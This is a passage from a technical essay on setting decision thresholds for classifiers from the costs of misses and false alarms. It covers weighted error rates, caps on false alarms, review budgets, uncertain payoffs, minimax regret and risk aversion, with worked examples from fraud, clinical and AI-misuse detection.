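Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.33 finds 29 more people and raises 88 more false alarms, or 3.03 for each extra person found. A clinic that would accept four needless assessments to find one more person should use 0.33, and one that would accept only two should use 0.5. If a missed person counts exactly three times as much as a false alarm, the total costs are practically equal, at 537 for 0.33 and 536 for 0.5.

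The counts are a better basis for this question than the thresholds. With calibrated scores, at least 33% of the people scoring between 0.33 and 0.5 would be misusers. In this test, 29 of the 117 were, or 25%. This is unsurprising, because the training had weighted misses three times as heavily as false alarms, which tends to push scores up. A clinician who answered by naming a threshold would therefore not have got what they asked for.

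The same counts show why the question should be about extra catches, not how bad each error is. When Washton and Toma scored only the errors and made a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold of 0.33 came out clearly ahead. When they kept that ratio but also assigned values to correct decisions, the threshold of 0.5 won, which means the implied payoff ratio B/L must have been below 3.03. L is the difference in value between leaving a healthy person alone and flagging them, so placing a high value on leaving them alone makes L much larger and lowers B/L.

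An analyst can also narrow the payoff ratio by offering the operator a series of choices. In the running example, lowering the threshold from 0.10 to 0.02 adds 23 false alarms per extra catch, and lowering it further to 0.01 adds 70 per extra catch. An operator who accepts the first change and refuses the second has a payoff ratio between 23 and 70, and so a break-even probability between 1.4% and 4.2%. Choices between intermediate thresholds would narrow the range further.

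The opioid study can't show how consistently people answer such questions, because its panel of five experts is hypothetical. Clinicians treating ovarian tumours disagree widely, which suggests that an analyst should ask several people and keep the spread of their answers as well as the average.

### Weights on error rates

Some developers weight the *rates* of the two errors instead of individual cases. The implied payoff ratio then depends on the base rate as well as the weights.

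One of the weightings in the opioid study gives 0.52 to the share of misusers caught, 0.23 to the share of non-misusers left alone, and 0.25 to the average of the two, so the two shares have total weights of 0.645 and 0.355. With these weights, catching one more misuser offsets about 14 false alarms, more than in any of the study's five cost scenarios, which go up to 10. This figure is much higher than the ratio of the weights, which is less than two to one, because one more catch raises the first share by 1/226, whereas one more false alarm lowers the second by only 1/1,711.

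Google DeepMind used weights of this kind for a misuse classifier. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose thresholds to minimize a weighted average of error rates on several sets of prompts:

- a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic
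- a weight of 5 for missed attacks
- a weight of 2 for false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks

The stated aim was to almost never flag ordinary prompts, while tolerating occasional false alarms on security questions. For ordinary traffic and attacks, the implied payoff ratio, or the number of false alarms one catch is worth, is (5/50) × (1 − π)/π, where π is the base rate of attacks. This is about 20 if 0.5% of prompts are attacks, and about 1,000 if one in 10,000 is. So a formula that appears to favour avoiding false alarms by ten to one can place a very high value on catching attacks when attacks are rare.

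The weights of 50 and 2 need the same adjustment. If harmless security questions were one twenty-fifth as common as other harmless prompts, a false alarm would count the same in either group.

Kramár and colleagues originally gave misses a weight of 1. This reduced false alarms but led to extremely high miss rates, so they raised the weight to 5. They looked at the error rates a weight produced and then changed the weight, which amounts to the same method as offering an operator a series of choices. They also tried hard limits on the false-alarm rate but found the resulting jumps in the measure confusing.

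### Capping the false-alarm rate

Hard limits are common elsewhere. In the Neyman–Pearson approach, statisticians set a maximum false-alarm rate, then choose the threshold that misses the fewest events within that limit. The review *Imbalanced classification* (2020) presents this as an alternative to methods that require the costs of errors.

The cap implies a payoff ratio even though nobody has to state one. The best classifier under a cap flags every case whose true probability is above some cut-off t, which is the right threshold for someone with a payoff ratio of (1 − t)/t. In the running example, a false-alarm rate of 1% means flagging cases with a signal above 2.33. A case exactly at that point has odds of 1 to 13.5, so the cap is right for an operator who values a catch at 13.5 false alarms, but the operator in the example values it at 49.

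| Cap on false-alarm rate | Resulting threshold | Implied payoff ratio | Events caught | False alarms | Payoff compared with never flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 33% | 2 | 139 | 100 | about 67,000 |
| 1% | 6.9% | 13.5 | 284 | 995 | about 129,000 |
| 5% | 1.3% | 74 | 402 | 4,975 | about 147,000 |
| 10% | 0.54% | 184 | 444 | 9,950 | about 118,000 |

The best false-alarm rate here is 3.5%. Choosing a round number instead costs about 21,000 a month at 1% and about 3,000 at 5%.

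The implied ratio also changes with the base rate, a defect shared by Youden's index. If events became twice as common, the 1% cap would imply a ratio of 6.7 instead of 13.5, even though the value of a catch stayed the same.

A cap still makes sense if a contract or regulator sets one, or if the harm from false alarms rises sharply at some point, which a constant L can't represent. This can happen when nurses start ignoring an alarm that sounds too often. An operator can also check that a cap is met using only non-events, which are plentiful when events are rare.

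Meeting a cap reliably requires some margin. If an operator has 10,000 past non-events and sets the threshold to flag exactly 100 of them, the true false-alarm rate is about as likely to be above 1% as below it. To be 95% sure of staying under 1%, the threshold should flag no more than about 83 of them. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) explains that a classifier learned from data can meet a cap only with high probability.

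A cap on the false-alarm rate can also be too little to determine the thresholds when a detector has more than one. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a detector with separate thresholds for a user's requests and for the AI model's assistance. Its developers first fix the gap between the two thresholds, then shift both together until the false-alarm rate on harmless conversations meets a target. Many pairs of thresholds would meet that target, so it doesn't determine the gap. If the scores were calibrated, a payoff ratio would determine both thresholds, because the same break-even probability would apply to each.

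#### Capping the share of alarms that are false

A limit on the *share of alarms* that are false is a different constraint, although people often use the same name for both. *Representation learning with a transformer by contrastive learning for money laundering detection* (Guéneau, Celisse and Delange, 2025) uses a statistical procedure that limits this share to set two thresholds, one for declaring accounts fraudulent and one for declaring them honest. Its abstract calls this share the false-positive rate. In the running example, a 1% false-alarm rate produces 995 false alarms and 284 catches, so 78% of the alarms are false.

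The limit matters in their field because, according to research they cite, 95% to 98% of the alarms from rule-based systems are false, or 19 to 49 false alarms for every catch. These are averages, so we can't tell from them how many false alarms banks would accept for one more catch. In the running example, the manager insists that half of all alarms be right, which averages one false alarm per catch, but the threshold of about 0.25 implies accepting three false alarms for one more catch.

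### A fixed number of reviews

The real limit is often staff. If the operator in the running example can review only the 1,000 highest-scoring cases each month, the threshold rises to about 0.09. At that threshold, the classifier catches 263 events and raises 737 false alarms, for a payoff of about 121,000.

When the number of reviews has a fixed limit, the exact payoff ratio matters less. Anyone who values a catch at more than about ten false alarms would choose the same 1,000 cases, so people who can't agree whether the ratio is 20 or 200 can still agree on the threshold.

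They will disagree about how many reviewers to hire. At this threshold, one more review is worth about 34 more than it costs, a difference economists call its shadow price. If overtime reviews cost 30 each instead of 10, the operator should buy them for every case with a score above 0.06. That adds about 460 reviews and 33 or 34 catches, for a net gain of about 2,900 a month.

The shadow price also changes with the workload. If the number of cases doubled and the team stayed the same size, the threshold would rise to about 0.175 and one more review would be worth about 78. If the operator kept the old threshold, the backlog would grow, and reviewing it in order of arrival would waste time on weaker cases.

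A limit on reviews can change which classifier is best. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (Shifman Abukasis, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a hospital with 1,000 people waiting for a COVID-19 test, 100 of them infected, and only 100 test kits. A missed infection costs $19 and a false alarm costs $1. The first model flags the 200 people with a high fever, of whom 80 are infected. With 200 kits, its errors would cost $500. But it gives all 200 people the same score, so the hospital has to pick 100 of them at random. It can then expect to find only 40 infected people, which raises the expected cost to $1,200.

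A second model flags only 80 people, of whom 60 are infected. It would be the worse choice with unlimited kits, but its cost of $780 is 35% lower than the first model's cost under the limit. Shifman Abukasis and colleagues find such models by adjusting the error costs during training until the number of flagged people fits the limit, so they can start from arbitrary costs. But the second model's advantage in this example comes from the first model's crude scores. A model that could rank the 200 feverish people by risk might do just as well without retraining.

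If acting helps some cases more than others, the operator should rank cases for the limited reviews by the expected gain from acting rather than by score. In the retention example, the customer with the lower risk was the better one to contact.

### When a review costs more than the event

Sometimes working out the payoffs shows that no threshold is worth using. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) tested fraud detection for AI agents that buy online services without a person approving each payment. Their traffic is synthetic but based on records from real payments, with a median of $0.007. They assume a human review costs $1, 143 times the median payment.

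Srivastava and Paul, of the company Gordon AI, set their threshold by capping the share of honest sessions the system could flag for review at 10%, and it flagged 6.5%. They applied the cap to the combined system because seven detectors with a 10% limit each would together have sent 47% of sessions to review. Raising the cap from 5% to 10% did not increase the share of attacks caught, which stayed at 44%.

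That procedure does not use the value of the payments. Srivastava and Paul added up the costs and found that running the system cost far more than the roughly $18 of payments it was protecting.

| Assumed cost per review | Total cost of running the detector | Multiple of the payments protected |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $23.74 | 1.3 |
| $0.25 | $41.50 | 2.3 |
| $1.00 | $130.27 | 7.2 |
| $5.00 | $603.73 | 33.3 |

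(The paper's text gives $138 instead of $130.27 for a $1 review, which doesn't affect the conclusion.) The total rises by about $118 for each dollar added to the cost of a review, so the test involved about 118 reviews. The other $12 or so of the $130.27 doesn't depend on the cost of reviewing and is presumably the cost of missed fraud. Even if reviews were free, costs would therefore be about two-thirds of the payments.

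With a $1 review, they put the break-even point at a median payment of about $0.05. This test is generous because it compares the detector's cost with the value of all payments, including honest ones. The card-fraud threshold c/A is much stricter and rules out a $1 review of any payment below $1.

A review can still be worthwhile if it prevents more than one loss. Srivastava and Paul suggest examining an agent once enough evidence has accumulated against it, rather than individual payments. The catch gain is then the sum of the future losses the review would prevent. In one fraud they describe, a genuine seller charges 30% above its listed price. On a service listed at $0.007, the overcharge is about a fifth of a cent, so a $1 review would have to prevent about 480 such overcharges to pay for itself.

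## Which threshold is best when the payoffs are uncertain?

Operators often know one payoff well and the other badly. Suppose the false-alarm loss L in the running example is still 10, but the catch gain B is either 100 or 880, and the operator considers the two values equally likely. Their average is 490, the value of B used so far. The break-even probability would be 9.1% if B were 100 and 1.1% if it were 880.

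Even without probabilities for the values of B, this range rules out most thresholds. Provost and Fawcett point out that a range of costs gives a range of slopes on the ROC curve, and so a section of the curve. Here the slopes run from 19.9 down to 2.3, which correspond to thresholds of 9.1% and 1.1%. At 9.1% the classifier catches 52% of events and flags 0.7% of non-events, and at 1.1% it catches 82% and flags 5.7%. A threshold above 9.1% or below 1.1% would be a mistake whichever value of B is right. Choosing a threshold between them requires another rule, and people disagree about which one to use.

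### Average the payoffs first, then compute the threshold

An operator who wants the highest expected payoff should replace each payoff by its mean, written E[L] and E[B]:

t = E[L] / (E[L] + E[B]).

If the payoffs were known, flagging a case with probability p of being an event would gain pB − (1 − p)L on average. Since they aren't known, the operator averages this expression over their possible values. The expression is linear in B and L, so its average is pE[B] − (1 − p)E[L]. This average is at least zero exactly when p is at least the threshold above.

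So the best threshold depends only on the means of the payoffs, not on their spread. In the example, E[B] is 490, so the best threshold is 10/500, or 2%, just as it would be if B were certain to be 490.

It is tempting to average the two break-even probabilities instead, which gives 5.1%. Here are the monthly payoffs, compared with never flagging.

| Threshold | If B is 100 | If B is 880 | Average |
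|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1% (best if B is 100) | 18,900 | 222,200 | 120,600 |
| 5.1% (average of thresholds) | 17,000 | 258,200 | 137,600 |
| 2.0% (from average payoffs) | 2,800 | 297,200 | 150,000 |
| 1.1% (best if B is 880) | −16,100 | 304,600 | 144,200 |

Averaging the thresholds loses about 12,300 a month, or 8% of the payoff. It does even worse than simply assuming that B is 880.

The proof holds only if the uncertainty about the payoffs is unrelated to whether the case is an event. Suppose B is 880 in months when an organised gang is active and 100 in other months, and a case with any given score is twice as likely to be fraud when the gang is active. Two-thirds of frauds then happen when the gang is active, so the average gain from catching a fraud is 620 rather than 490, and the best threshold is 1.6%. In general, the operator needs the mean of B among events and the mean of L among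 non-events.

Both means should also be averages over cases near the threshold. An operator who estimates B from past catches is mostly using high-scoring cases. If large frauds tend to score higher than small ones, that estimate will be too high for borderline cases, and the resulting threshold will be too low.

The same formula applies when payoffs vary from case to case but the operator can't see how, and so can't set a separate threshold for each case.

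### When averaging the thresholds is right

Averaging the thresholds isn't always wrong, and some of the literature makes an assumption under which it is correct. To see when, let S = L + B be the total stakes. The expected gain from flagging a case is then S(p − t\*), where t\* is the break-even probability L/S. Averaging this over the uncertainty gives a best threshold of

E[S·t\*] / E[S],

which is an average of the possible break-even probabilities, weighted by how much is at stake in each. In the example the total stakes are 110 when t\* is 9.1% and 890 when it is 1.1%. The weighted average is 2%, the same answer as before. The plain average of 5.1% gives equal influence to a scenario in which an eighth as much is at stake.

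If the total stakes, L + B, are independent of how they split between L and B, the weights cancel and the best threshold is the plain average of the break-even probabilities. For example, suppose L + B is 500 in both scenarios. L is then 45.5 in the scenario with a break-even probability of 9.1%, and 5.6 in the one with 1.1%. The mean of L is 25.5, so the best threshold is 25.5/500, or 5.1%.

Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, compares classifiers by averaging their losses over the plausible cost splits. The general formula weights each split by the stakes that go with it, and these weights reduce to the plain probabilities of the splits only if the stakes and the split are independent. Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Flach (2019), in *Setting decision thresholds when operating conditions are uncertain*, assume this independence throughout. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary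 Classifiers* (2025) likewise describes Hand's measure with a probability distribution over the split alone. This simplifies the formulas, but an operator who uses such a distribution to set a threshold also assumes independence.

The assumption that the stakes and the break-even probability are independent fails when the cost of a review is known but the harm from a missed event is not, because a larger harm raises the stakes and lowers the break-even probability.

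Averaging the thresholds instead of the costs does little harm when the two error costs add up to a similar total in each scenario. In an example from Ferri and colleagues, the designer of a spam filter assumes that blocking a good message costs $0.28 and letting spam through costs $0.04. For the actual user, the costs are $0.21 and $0.07. The thresholds are therefore 87.5% for the designer and 75% for the user, so a message with an 80% chance of being spam gets through when the filter should have blocked it. If the designer thought the two sets of costs equally likely, averaging the costs would give a threshold of 81.7%, and averaging the thresholds would give 81.3%. The results are close because the costs total $0.32 in one case and $0.28 in the other.

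Health economists have debated the same question for cost-effectiveness ratios. In *Estimating CE Ratios under Second-order Uncertainty*, Stinnett and Paltiel (1997) concluded that the ratio of mean cost to mean effect follows from the foundations of cost-effectiveness analysis, whereas the mean of the possible ratios is internally inconsistent and can lead to inefficient choices. The same reasoning applies to a break-even probability, which is also a ratio.

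#### Combining the answers of several experts

This is a problem for anyone who asks experts how many false alarms they would accept to catch one case, because the answers give the ratio of the two error costs but not their size. For example, the clinicians' thresholds for ovarian tumours ranged from 5% to 40%. If an analyst considers these two extremes equally likely to be right, the combined threshold depends on what the clinicians are assumed to agree about.

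| What both clinicians agree on | Combined threshold |
|---|---|
| How bad a needless extensive operation is (L) | 8.9% |
| The total stakes (L + B) | 22.5% |
| How much a malignancy patient gains from the extensive operation (B) | 26.5% |

The analyst also has to ask the clinicians why they disagree, because averaging the 5% and the 40% cannot show which row applies. The best threshold is closer to 26.5% if they disagree about how much extensive surgery harms healthy women, and closer to 8.9% if they disagree about how much it benefits women with cancer.

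### A long upper tail lowers the threshold

People often express uncertainty about harm as a multiple, as in "about 500, but it could be several times more or less". Values far above the middle of such a range raise the mean by more than values far below reduce it. The mean of B is therefore higher than the middle value, and the best threshold is lower than the one calculated from the middle value.

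The table below assumes that B has a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The median of B is 490 in every row, and L is 10.

| Range that contains B with 90% probability | Mean of B | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 490 | 490 | 2.0% |
| 163 to 1,470 (a factor of 3) | 612 | 1.6% |
| 98 to 2,450 (a factor of 5) | 791 | 1.2% |
| 49 to 4,900 (a factor of 10) | 1,305 | 0.8% |

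An operator who is unsure of B by a factor of ten should therefore set the threshold at well under half the value implied by the best guess of 490. Uncertainty about L raises the threshold instead, because the mean of L is higher if false alarms might do much more damage than expected, for instance by driving away good customers.

A small chance of a disaster can have the same effect as a wide range. If a miss usually costs 500 but has a 1% chance of costing 50,000, the mean of B roughly doubles to 985 and the threshold falls to 1.0%.

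The expected-payoff rule is easiest to attack here, because half of the mean harm comes from an outcome with an estimated probability of 1%, and nobody can say with much confidence whether the true figure is 1% or 0.2%. Some heavy-tailed distributions have no finite mean, and an operator who applied the rule to one of them would flag everything. One remedy is to cap the harm at the most the operator could lose, such as the account balance. Another is to choose the threshold without assigning probabilities to the payoffs.

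### Minimising the largest regret

An operator who can give a range for B but not probabilities can choose the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the payoff lost by using a given threshold instead of the best one for the true payoffs. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) describes the general method for a decision-maker whose utilities are known only imprecisely. The method is to find each option's largest regret across the allowed set of utilities, then choose the option for which that regret is smallest.

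Suppose the operator knows only that B lies between 100 and 880. A threshold's regret is the best achievable payoff minus the threshold's own payoff. To find the largest regret, the operator needs to check only the two ends of the range. A fixed threshold's payoff is a straight line in B. The best achievable payoff is the highest of many such lines, one for each threshold, so it curves upwards. The gap between that curve and any one of the lines is therefore always largest at one of the ends. *Linear Objective Problems* (2026) cites the corresponding result for optimization problems with interval uncertainty, where the maximum regret always occurs in an extreme scenario.

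If L is also uncertain, the operator still needs to check only two cases: the lowest L with the highest B, and the highest L with the lowest B.

| Threshold | Regret if B is 100 | Regret if B is 880 |
|---|---|---|
| 9.1% | 0 | 82,300 |
| 5.1% | 1,900 | 46,300 |
| 2.4% | 12,200 | 12,200 |
| 2.0% | 16,100 | 7,400 |
| 1.1% | 35,000 | 0 |

Raising the threshold reduces the regret at B = 100 and increases it at B = 880, so the maximum regret is lowest where the two are equal, at a threshold of about 2.4%. Using this threshold costs the operator at most about 12,200 a month more than the best threshold would, wherever B lies in the range.

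*Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) calls minimax regret "especially suitable" when there is no information about how likely the different utilities are, because it guarantees a bound on the loss. If the bound is too loose, the analyst can ask the decision-maker more questions to narrow the range of possible utilities, and stop once the remaining regret is acceptable.

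The protection this rule gives also costs little in this example. If the two values of B really are equally likely, using a threshold of 2.4% instead of 2.0% loses only about 450 a month on average.

#### What is wrong with it

Without probabilities, the threshold depends heavily on the ends of the range. If the operator raises the upper end from 880 to 1,760 as a precaution, the threshold drops from 2.4% to 1.4%. If the operator used probabilities and gave the new value a 1% chance, the threshold would barely change. Setting a range also requires a judgement about probability, since somebody has to decide which values are too unlikely to include.

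Unlike the expected-payoff threshold, the minimax-regret threshold also depends on the classifier. With a weaker signal, averaging 1.5 among events instead of 2.5, it would be 2.2%. The difference is small here, but this dependence means the operator has to know the ROC curve and recalculate the threshold whenever the model changes.

The more fundamental objections concern consistency. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) shows that adding an option nobody wants can change which of the other options minimax regret selects. This can easily happen with thresholds. Suppose a vendor's software offers only two settings, 2% and 2.5%, and B is 100 or 880. The largest regret is about 5,000 for 2% and 6,500 for 2.5%, so the operator picks 2%. Then the vendor adds a 10% setting. Its regret is more than 80,000 if B is 880, so the operator won't choose it. But it does well if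 B is 100, which raises the other two settings' regret in that scenario. Their largest regrets are now about 16,000 for 2% and 11,000 for 2.5%, so the operator switches to 2.5%.

*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* also gives an example with three options whose rankings form a cycle. When only two of them are available at a time, the rule ranks y above x, z above y, and x above z.

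How much this matters depends on the list of options. If the operator always measures regret against every possible threshold, the list is fixed and the vendor's third setting changes nothing. With a smooth ROC curve and a single range for B, the option that minimax regret selects is also always best under some assignment of probabilities, so the same paper's further objection, that it can select an option that is best under none, doesn't apply. For example, someone maximising expected payoff would choose the 2.4% threshold if they gave B = 880 a 40% chance and B = 100 a 60% chance. The remaining objection is that these odds come from the shape of the ROC curve and the operator never chose them.

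### Minimising the largest cost

Some researchers minimize the worst total cost instead of the worst regret. Wang and Tang (2012), in *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs*, consider a finite list of cost tables, perhaps one from each expert, and look for the classifier with the lowest worst-case total cost across the tables. They prove that, however long the list is, this classifier is either the best one for a single table or the best compromise between two of them.

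For example, suppose one expert puts L at 10 and B at 490, and another puts L at 30 and B at 200. If correct decisions cost nothing, as Wang and Tang assume, a high threshold is expensive under the first expert's figures and a low one is expensive under the second's. At a threshold of 3.2%, the total cost is about 98,000 a month under either expert's figures, and any other threshold raises one of the two totals.

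In the running example, the method is very pessimistic. Every possible classifier costs at least as much under the table with B = 880 as under the one with B = 100, so the B = 880 table alone determines the threshold, which is 1.1%. If B turns out to be 100, an operator using that threshold does worse than one who never flags anything.

The result also depends on the baseline. If the operator records gains from catches instead of costs of misses, with the same L and B, the worst scenario becomes B = 100, because each catch then brings in less. Guarding against that scenario gives a threshold of 9.1%. The expected-payoff rule and minimax regret don't depend on the baseline, since both use only differences within a column of the payoff table. A rule based on total cost can be reasonable only if the table records what the operator ends up with.

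In *Learning with cost intervals*, Liu and Zhou (2010) accounted for this kind of uncertainty when training support vector machines, which separate two classes by a boundary with as wide a margin as possible. They assumed that a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs some amount within a known interval. According to Wang and Tang, the training mainly reduces the total cost at the top of the interval, and secondarily the cost at its midpoint. Liu and Zhou report that their method reduces risk by 60% more than a standard cost-sensitive support vector machine that treats the expected cost as the true one.

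This is consistent with the expected-payoff rule, which uses exactly the expected cost, because Liu and Zhou want a classifier that performs well for *every* cost in the interval, while the rule aims only for the best average payoff. An operator with calibrated scores who cares about the average has no reason to retrain.

Wang and Tang object to Liu and Zhou's fixing the cost of a false alarm at 1. Dividing each expert's table by its own false-alarm cost, L, is harmless when there is only one table, but it makes total costs from different tables impossible to compare. For the two experts above, the rescaled payoff pairs are 1 and 49 for the first and 1 and 6.7 for the second. The first table now looks worse for every classifier, so it alone determines the threshold, which falls from the compromise of 3.2% to 2% even though neither expert has changed their mind.

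### Risk aversion can move the threshold either way

The expected-payoff rule assumes that a gain of 100,000 exactly makes up for a loss of 100,000. That may not be true for a small company that could go bankrupt. Hupman (2022), in *Cutoff Threshold Decisions for Classification Algorithms with Risk Aversion*, finds that the best threshold for a risk-averse decision-maker can be higher or lower than the risk-neutral one, so being cautious doesn't always mean flagging more cases. The direction depends on the application, in particular on the proportion of events and the ratio of the costs.

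Suppose two operators both have L = 10 and a B that is equally likely to be 100 or 880.

- **A hospital-style problem.** A missed event costs 110 or 890, and a review costs 10. The month goes badly if the harm turns out to be large, and that is when extra reviews help most. Flagging works like insurance, so risk aversion lowers the threshold.
- **A debt-collection problem.** A miss costs nothing, but each catch recovers money, worth 100 or 880 after the cost of the review. The month goes badly if the recoveries turn out to be small, and that is when extra reviews are most likely to waste money. Flagging is a gamble, so risk aversion raises the threshold.

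Suppose both operators value an amount of money w at −exp(−w/100,000), a standard formula for risk aversion. They would then be roughly indifferent between accepting and refusing a coin toss that wins 100,000 or loses 50,000. If we ignore chance variation in the monthly counts, the best threshold is 1.5% for the first operator and 5.6% for the second. Without risk aversion, it would be 2% for both.

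Hupman also finds that the risk-averse threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs, not their magnitude. In this example the magnitude does matter. If every payoff were a hundredth as large, both operators' thresholds would return to almost exactly 2%, because neither could have a month bad enough to worry about. Similarly, a large bank or retailer whose monthly fraud losses are small relative to its reserves can use the mean payoffs without adjusting for risk.

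## How much is lost when the payoffs are misjudged?

A threshold computed from rough payoffs will almost always be somewhat wrong, but the error affects only the cases that score between that threshold and the right one. If the right threshold is 2% and the operator uses 10%, the operator will mishandle a case that scores 5% but not one that scores 1% or 30%.

Flagging a case with probability p gains (L + B)(p − t\*) on average, so making the wrong decision about it loses (L + B)|p − t\*|. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove this for any classifier after calibration, and Sharma (2026), in *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds*, uses the same expression with L + B scaled to 1. The regret of a threshold t is the sum of these losses over the cases between t and t\*:

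regret = (L + B) × ∫ |p − t\*| f(p) dp, taken between t and t\*.

Here f is the density of scores, in cases per month. In the running example, about 2,980 cases a month score between 2% and 10%, and 125 of them are events. The average score of these cases is 4.2%, which is 2.2 percentage points above break-even, so leaving a case alone loses an average of 500 × 0.022, or 11 units. The total loss is about 33,000 units a month, which is the difference between the payoffs found earlier for these two thresholds (150,000 and 117,000).

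### Why small errors are cheap

If t is close to t\*, the density hardly changes between them, and the integral is approximately

regret ≈ ½(L + B) f(t\*)(t − t\*)².

The loss grows with the square of the error in the threshold because doubling the error doubles both the number of mishandled cases and the average loss on each. In the running example, about 1,600 cases a month fall in each percentage point of score near 2%. An operator who uses a threshold of 2.2% instead of 2% therefore mishandles about 320 cases a month and loses an average of half a unit on each, for a total of 160 units, or 0.1% of the payoff.

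With rare events, the approximation soon becomes inaccurate because scores cluster near zero and their density falls steeply as the score rises. It gives a regret of about 4,000 at thresholds of both 1% and 3%, but the true regret is 8,400 at 1% and 2,500 at 3%.

Log-odds work better. Close to t\*, a small difference in log-odds, multiplied by t\*(1 − t\*), gives the difference in probability. Since (L + B)t\* equals L, the regret becomes

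regret ≈ ½L(1 − t\*) g (ln k)²,

where g is the number of cases per unit of log-odds around t\* and k is the factor by which the payoff ratio is wrong. In the running example g is about 3,150, so a factor of two should cost about 7,400 a month. The exact loss is 6,600 if the operator undervalues catches and 8,100 if the operator overvalues them.

### The cost of a wrong payoff ratio

The table below gives exact losses for larger errors. The true payoff ratio is 49 in every row.

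| Payoff ratio the operator assumes | Threshold | Monthly payoff | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 (ten times too low) | 16.9% | 96,900 | 35% |
| 9.8 (five times too low) | 9.3% | 119,900 | 20% |
| 16.3 (three times too low) | 5.8% | 134,500 | 10% |
| 24.5 (half the true ratio) | 3.9% | 143,400 | 4.4% |
| 49 (correct) | 2.0% | 150,000 | 0 |
| 98 (double the true ratio) | 1.0% | 141,800 | 5.4% |
| 147 (three times too high) | 0.68% | 128,500 | 14% |
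| 245 (five times too high) | 0.41% | 101,600 | 32% |
| 490 (ten times too high) | 0.20% | 45,900 | 69% |

Misjudging the payoffs by a factor of two, in either direction, loses about 5%. Misjudging them by a factor of ten causes a serious loss, which is twice as large if the operator has overvalued catches rather than undervalued them. Overvaluing catches sets the threshold too low, and because low scores are far more common than high ones, this adds many cases that aren't worth reviewing. A threshold of 0.20% produces 18,600 false alarms a month.

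Undervaluing catches sets the threshold too high, but every case above it is still worth flagging, so using the classifier is never worse than flagging nothing. Overvaluing catches does make it worse than flagging nothing if the assumed ratio is more than about 15 times too high.

Opposite errors by different people don't cancel. If one team assumes half the true ratio and another assumes double, each loses around 5% on its own cases, even though their average may be about right.

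Kang and Mussmann argue that even approximate costs are more informative than the usual assumption that all errors cost the same. In the running example, treating the two errors as equally bad gives a threshold of 0.5, which loses 69% of the payoff. A guess at the payoff ratio has to be about ten times too high to lose as much.

### Flat maxima

Decision analysts have known for decades that expected payoffs change little near the best choice. They call this a flat maximum. Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, remark that the phenomenon has been "rediscovered, with dismay, perhaps a dozen times". It dismayed psychologists because they often pay volunteers for correct answers in perception experiments, and a flat maximum gives a volunteer little reason to answer carefully.

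In one example, a volunteer earns one cent for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and the probability that the right answer is "yes" is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A volunteer who answers "yes" when that probability exceeds a threshold t earns ½ + t − t² cents on average, which peaks at 0.75 cents when t = ½. With a threshold of ¼ or ¾, the volunteer earns 0.69 cents, only 8% less. Even picking a new threshold at random on every trial reduces average earnings by no more than 12% from the peak.

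But these percentages make the maximum look flatter than it is, because they include money that the volunteer could earn by guessing. Guessing earns half a cent, so paying attention adds at most a quarter of a cent. The two thresholds that lose 8% of the total lose 25% of that added amount.

The same problem affects their result for signals with a bell-shaped distribution. They find that moving the cut-off by one standard deviation loses about 10% or less when payoffs are symmetric. In the running example, moving it up by the same amount loses 40% of the payoff, and moving it down loses 83%. Part of the difference comes from the baseline against which the loss is measured. With equally common classes, symmetric payoffs and the running example's signal, the loss would be 11% of total earnings but 26% of the improvement over guessing. The rest of the difference comes from the rarity of events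 and the unequal payoffs.

Winterfeldt and Edwards also warn that a small percentage loss can be a lot of money. A 1% loss on a $1 billion decision is $10 million.

#### When the maximum isn't flat

The squared error in the regret formula depends on scores being spread out. Some classifiers, such as small decision trees, produce only a few different scores. Suppose 3,000 cases a month all score exactly 3%. Raising the threshold from 2% to 2.9% has no effect on them, but raising it to 3.1% drops all 3,000 at once and loses 15,000.

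Dominitz and Manski calculate the largest possible regret from using the wrong threshold in a population with four types of people, where the model predicts each type's probability correctly and the best threshold is 0.5. On a scale where L + B is 1, the largest possible regret rises from zero at a threshold of 0.5 to 0.40 at a threshold of 0.9. Regret reaches 0.40 when everyone's probability is just under 0.9, because the wrong threshold then leaves everyone untreated and loses about 0.4 per person. The worst-case loss therefore grows in proportion to the error in the threshold, not its square. An operator can rule out this case without outcome data by counting how many scores lie near the threshold.

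Sharma proves a similar result for errors in the score. If the users of a model have thresholds spread over a range, their average loss from a small error in a score is proportional to the square of the error. If many of them share exactly the same threshold, the loss can be proportional to the error itself.

### Testing a threshold against other payoffs

The sensitivity table assumes that the true ratio is 49, but a real operator doesn't know the true ratio. The usual remedy is a one-way analysis, in which the analyst keeps the chosen threshold and varies one payoff over its plausible range. Here the threshold is 2%, L is 10 and B varies.

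| True catch gain B | Best threshold | Payoff at the best threshold | Payoff at 2% | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1% | 18,900 | 2,800 | 16,100 |
| 245 | 3.9% | 62,500 | 57,500 | 5,000 |
| 490 | 2.0% | 150,000 | 150,000 | 0 |
| 880 | 1.1% | 304,600 | 297,200 | 7,400 |

The last column matters most. An analyst who looked only at the second column would see the best threshold move by a factor of eight and wrongly conclude that the decision was extremely sensitive to B. *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information* (Felli and Hazen, 1998) criticizes the sensitivity measures common in medicine on the same grounds, because they reflect how likely the best decision is to change but not how much the payoff changes with it. Such measures are especially unhelpful for a threshold, because almost any change in the payoffs moves the best threshold a little.

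Percentage losses can also mislead. At B = 245, an operator who uses the 2% threshold has overvalued catches by a factor of two and loses 8%, compared with 5.4% in the earlier table. The loss in units is smaller, but the percentage is higher because the payoff has shrunk proportionally more.

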